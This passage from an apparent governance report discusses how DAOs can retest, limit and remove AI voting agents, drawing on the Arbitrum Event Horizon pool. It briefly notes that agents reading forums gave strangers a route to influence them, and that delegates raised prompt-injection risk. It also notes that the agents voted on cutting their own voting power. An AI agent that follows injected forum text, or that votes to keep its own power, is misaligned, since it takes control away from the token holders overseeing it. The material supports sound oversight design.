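A short retest might consist of the attacks that the reviewers held back and a replay of 60 old proposals. Both can run automatically in a day or two. The agent passes if the attacks succeed no more often than the programme's limit allows and only a few votes change. Otherwise it goes to a full review, and the old version stays in use during that review.

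Each update should be compared with the version that last passed a full review. If ten updates each change two votes out of 60 compared with the previous version, each one looks harmless, but together they could have changed 20. As an exception, the operator should be able to install a security fix immediately, tell the programme the same day and run the retest afterwards.

The list depends on operators reporting their changes. Regular checks of the running version, described earlier, can catch some unreported changes.

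### Event Horizon

Arbitrum had no such list when it lent 7 million ARB to a pool of human voters that later became a pool of AI agents. The original proposal, Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024), asked for the tokens for one year to give small holders more influence. Anyone could get a free pass, and the whole pool would vote with the majority of participating pass holders. A committee of five could force the pool to abstain. Event Horizon thought a rogue vote "virtually impossible" because the pool would hold only a small minority of the votes.

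The security firm OpenZeppelin reviewed the proposal before the loan. Its *Event Horizon Proposal Review* was useful, but none of it concerned AI agents. OpenZeppelin found that the code for counting the pool's votes ran off the blockchain and wasn't open to inspection, and that a single key controlled the contract behind the passes. It also doubted that three of the five committee members could notice a bad vote and sign a veto within the 24 hours available. It recommended a longer window and a power to recall the tokens in an emergency.

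Event Horizon had hoped that thousands of people would vote through the pool, but it reported that only 10 to 15 voted on each proposal in the first six months. With 15 voters, eight people could direct all 7 million ARB. Event Horizon first raised the idea of AI voting agents in an update on 4 December 2024. Then someone used several identities to sway the pool, apparently as a prank, and Event Horizon responded by moving all voting to agents. It could then read every user's conversation with their agent and freeze groups of agents that looked suspicious. This made fake voters easier to stop, but it also let Event Horizon decide whose agents could vote. Event Horizon acknowledged that this was more centralised, but considered it justified because the votes were free.

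It also promised to "expand" the veto window to 22 hours, so the window must have been even shorter in practice. OpenZeppelin had already called 24 hours too short.

Within two weeks, the pool had about 150 agents. They could also draft comments and had started to read forum discussions, which gave strangers a new way to influence them. Event Horizon was considering social media feeds and a mode in which agents would vote with a delegate's power. Most of these changes would have triggered at least a retest under the table above.

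Event Horizon argued that its mission had not changed, since the aim had always been more voters and users could still tell their agent exactly how to vote. L2BEAT, a research company and Arbitrum delegate, called the agents a good idea but outside the scope of the original proposal. Both positions are reasonable. A programme should therefore write down in advance what counts as a new mandate, because an operator can sincerely believe that it is doing the same job with better tools.

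To address the delegates' concerns, Event Horizon offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. This would have reduced the risk, but the pool would then have voted only when its choice made no difference. The offer also depended on Event Horizon's own judgement of which votes were close. An opponent could have made the pool abstain by holding back votes so that the result looked close.

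In May 2025, L2BEAT's *Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* offered a choice between keeping the pool's delegation at 7 million ARB, cutting it to 100,000 ARB, and ending it. L2BEAT argued that 100,000 ARB would leave the pool a meaningful delegate without letting it swing a vote. Event Horizon supported the proposal.

The strongest argument for keeping the full amount concerned quorum rather than AI. Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum for constitutional votes and was about to consider lowering it from 5% to 4.5%. In *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one delegate calculated that removing 7 million reliable votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit of lowering the quorum. But a quorum is supposed to show that enough people took part, and the agents' votes were doubtful evidence of that. The delegate group SEEDGov noted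 that 187 agents were active but only 18 people had voted in December, and asked who controlled the agents. Others wanted a middle option of 500,000 or 1 million ARB, which L2BEAT didn't add.

Delegates who wanted to end the loan argued that Event Horizon should have asked for consent first. They feared that if it kept any power, other recipients would learn that they could change their purpose and apologise later. The advisory firm Entropy favoured a small delegation but abstained because it wanted to delay the cut by a week, until after the quorum vote.

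| Option | Votes (million ARB) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to 100,000 ARB | 139.13 | 69.8% |
| End the delegation | 15.84 | 7.9% |
| Keep 7 million ARB | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Abstain | 43.45 | 21.8% |

Event Horizon reported in *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* that its users and agents also voted among themselves, and that 189 of 218 chose the cut. They were deciding how to cast 7 million votes in a ballot on whether to reduce that same voting power, and nothing would have stopped them from voting to keep it. A recusal rule like the one in referendum 1754 would have asked them to consider not taking part in the ballot.

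The cut greatly reduced the possible damage. At that ballot's turnout, 7 million ARB was 3.5% of the votes and 100,000 ARB was 0.05%. If a close race can end anywhere between 45% and 55%, as assumed earlier, capturing the pool could have changed about 35% of close results before the cut and 0.5% after it. With the 1 million ARB that some delegates wanted, it could have changed about 5%.

The vote also ratified the use of AI agents, although nobody appears to have tested them. Delegates discussing Event Horizon's plans had mentioned prompt injection and unknown ways of attacking language models. In effect, the DAO limited the amount it lent instead of reviewing the agents. That was reasonable for 100,000 ARB, but it gave the DAO no evidence for deciding whether to lend more later.

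### Removing an agent

Arbitrum could act fairly quickly for a DAO because the original terms allowed it to recall the tokens through an off-chain vote. L2BEAT posted its proposal on 22 May and voting ended on 5 June. The Multisig Support Service, which held the tokens for the DAO, then began returning 6.9 million ARB. A two-week process would be far too slow if someone had stolen a key.

The last 100,000 ARB took much longer to return. The loan was for one year from September 2024, but the tokens were still in Event Horizon's wallet on 1 April 2026, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026). The foundation, which had taken over the wallets, returned the tokens to the treasury by the end of June. There is no sign that the DAO voted to extend the loan. An end date is useful only if someone is responsible for enforcing it, or if anyone can enforce it, as with the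 ENS council's contract.

The options for stopping an agent differ in speed and in what they do to votes it has already cast.

| Who acts | How fast | Effect on votes already cast |
|---|---|---|
| Operator switches the agent off | Minutes, if willing and awake | None, though on Polkadot the operator can also change votes on open referenda |
| Lender withdraws the delegation on Polkadot | The next block, seconds later | They lose the lent weight if the referendum is still open |
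| Lender withdraws it in a DAO that counts power from a snapshot | Seconds, but only for later proposals | None |
| DAO votes to end the loan | About two weeks for Event Horizon | Depends on how the DAO counts delegations |
| Veto body cancels a proposal | Within the timelock, two days at ENS | The votes stand, but the proposal doesn't take effect |

The snapshot that protects a DAO against flash loans also lets an agent keep its delegated votes on every proposal whose snapshot came before the token holder withdrew the delegation. With OpenZeppelin's standard Governor contracts, an account can't change a vote once it is cast, so an honest operator can't correct a mistake. OpenZeppelin offers an optional extension that lets token holders override their delegate's vote, and a DAO that plans to admit AI delegates should consider it.

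On Polkadot, the lender has to withdraw the delegation separately for each track, so it should prepare one transaction in advance that combines the withdrawals. The tokens stay locked for the period the lender chose, but the lender can still vote with them.

A programme should separate suspension from removal. One named person, with a deputy for holidays, should be able to suspend an agent on suspicion alone, since a mistaken suspension would make the agent miss a few votes. Removal can then wait for evidence and the operator's reply. Under Arbitrum's July 2025 rules, a person needs 500,000 ARB of voting power, or a sponsor who has it, to call a vote on cancelling a programme. At least 3% of the votable supply must then support cancellation. These requirements are sensible for ending a programme, but meeting them would take too long when a hijacked agent has to be stopped the same night.

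Removing an agent can't undo the result of a closed referendum, but the programme can still work out which results the agent may have changed. Switching the agent's vote from aye to nay moves the margin by twice its voting power, so for a simple majority vote, the programme only needs to examine proposals that passed by less than that. For an agent with 200,000 votes, this means a margin under 400,000, which will often leave a short list. If the DAO pays a grant on that list in instalments, it can withhold the next one while people reread the proposal.
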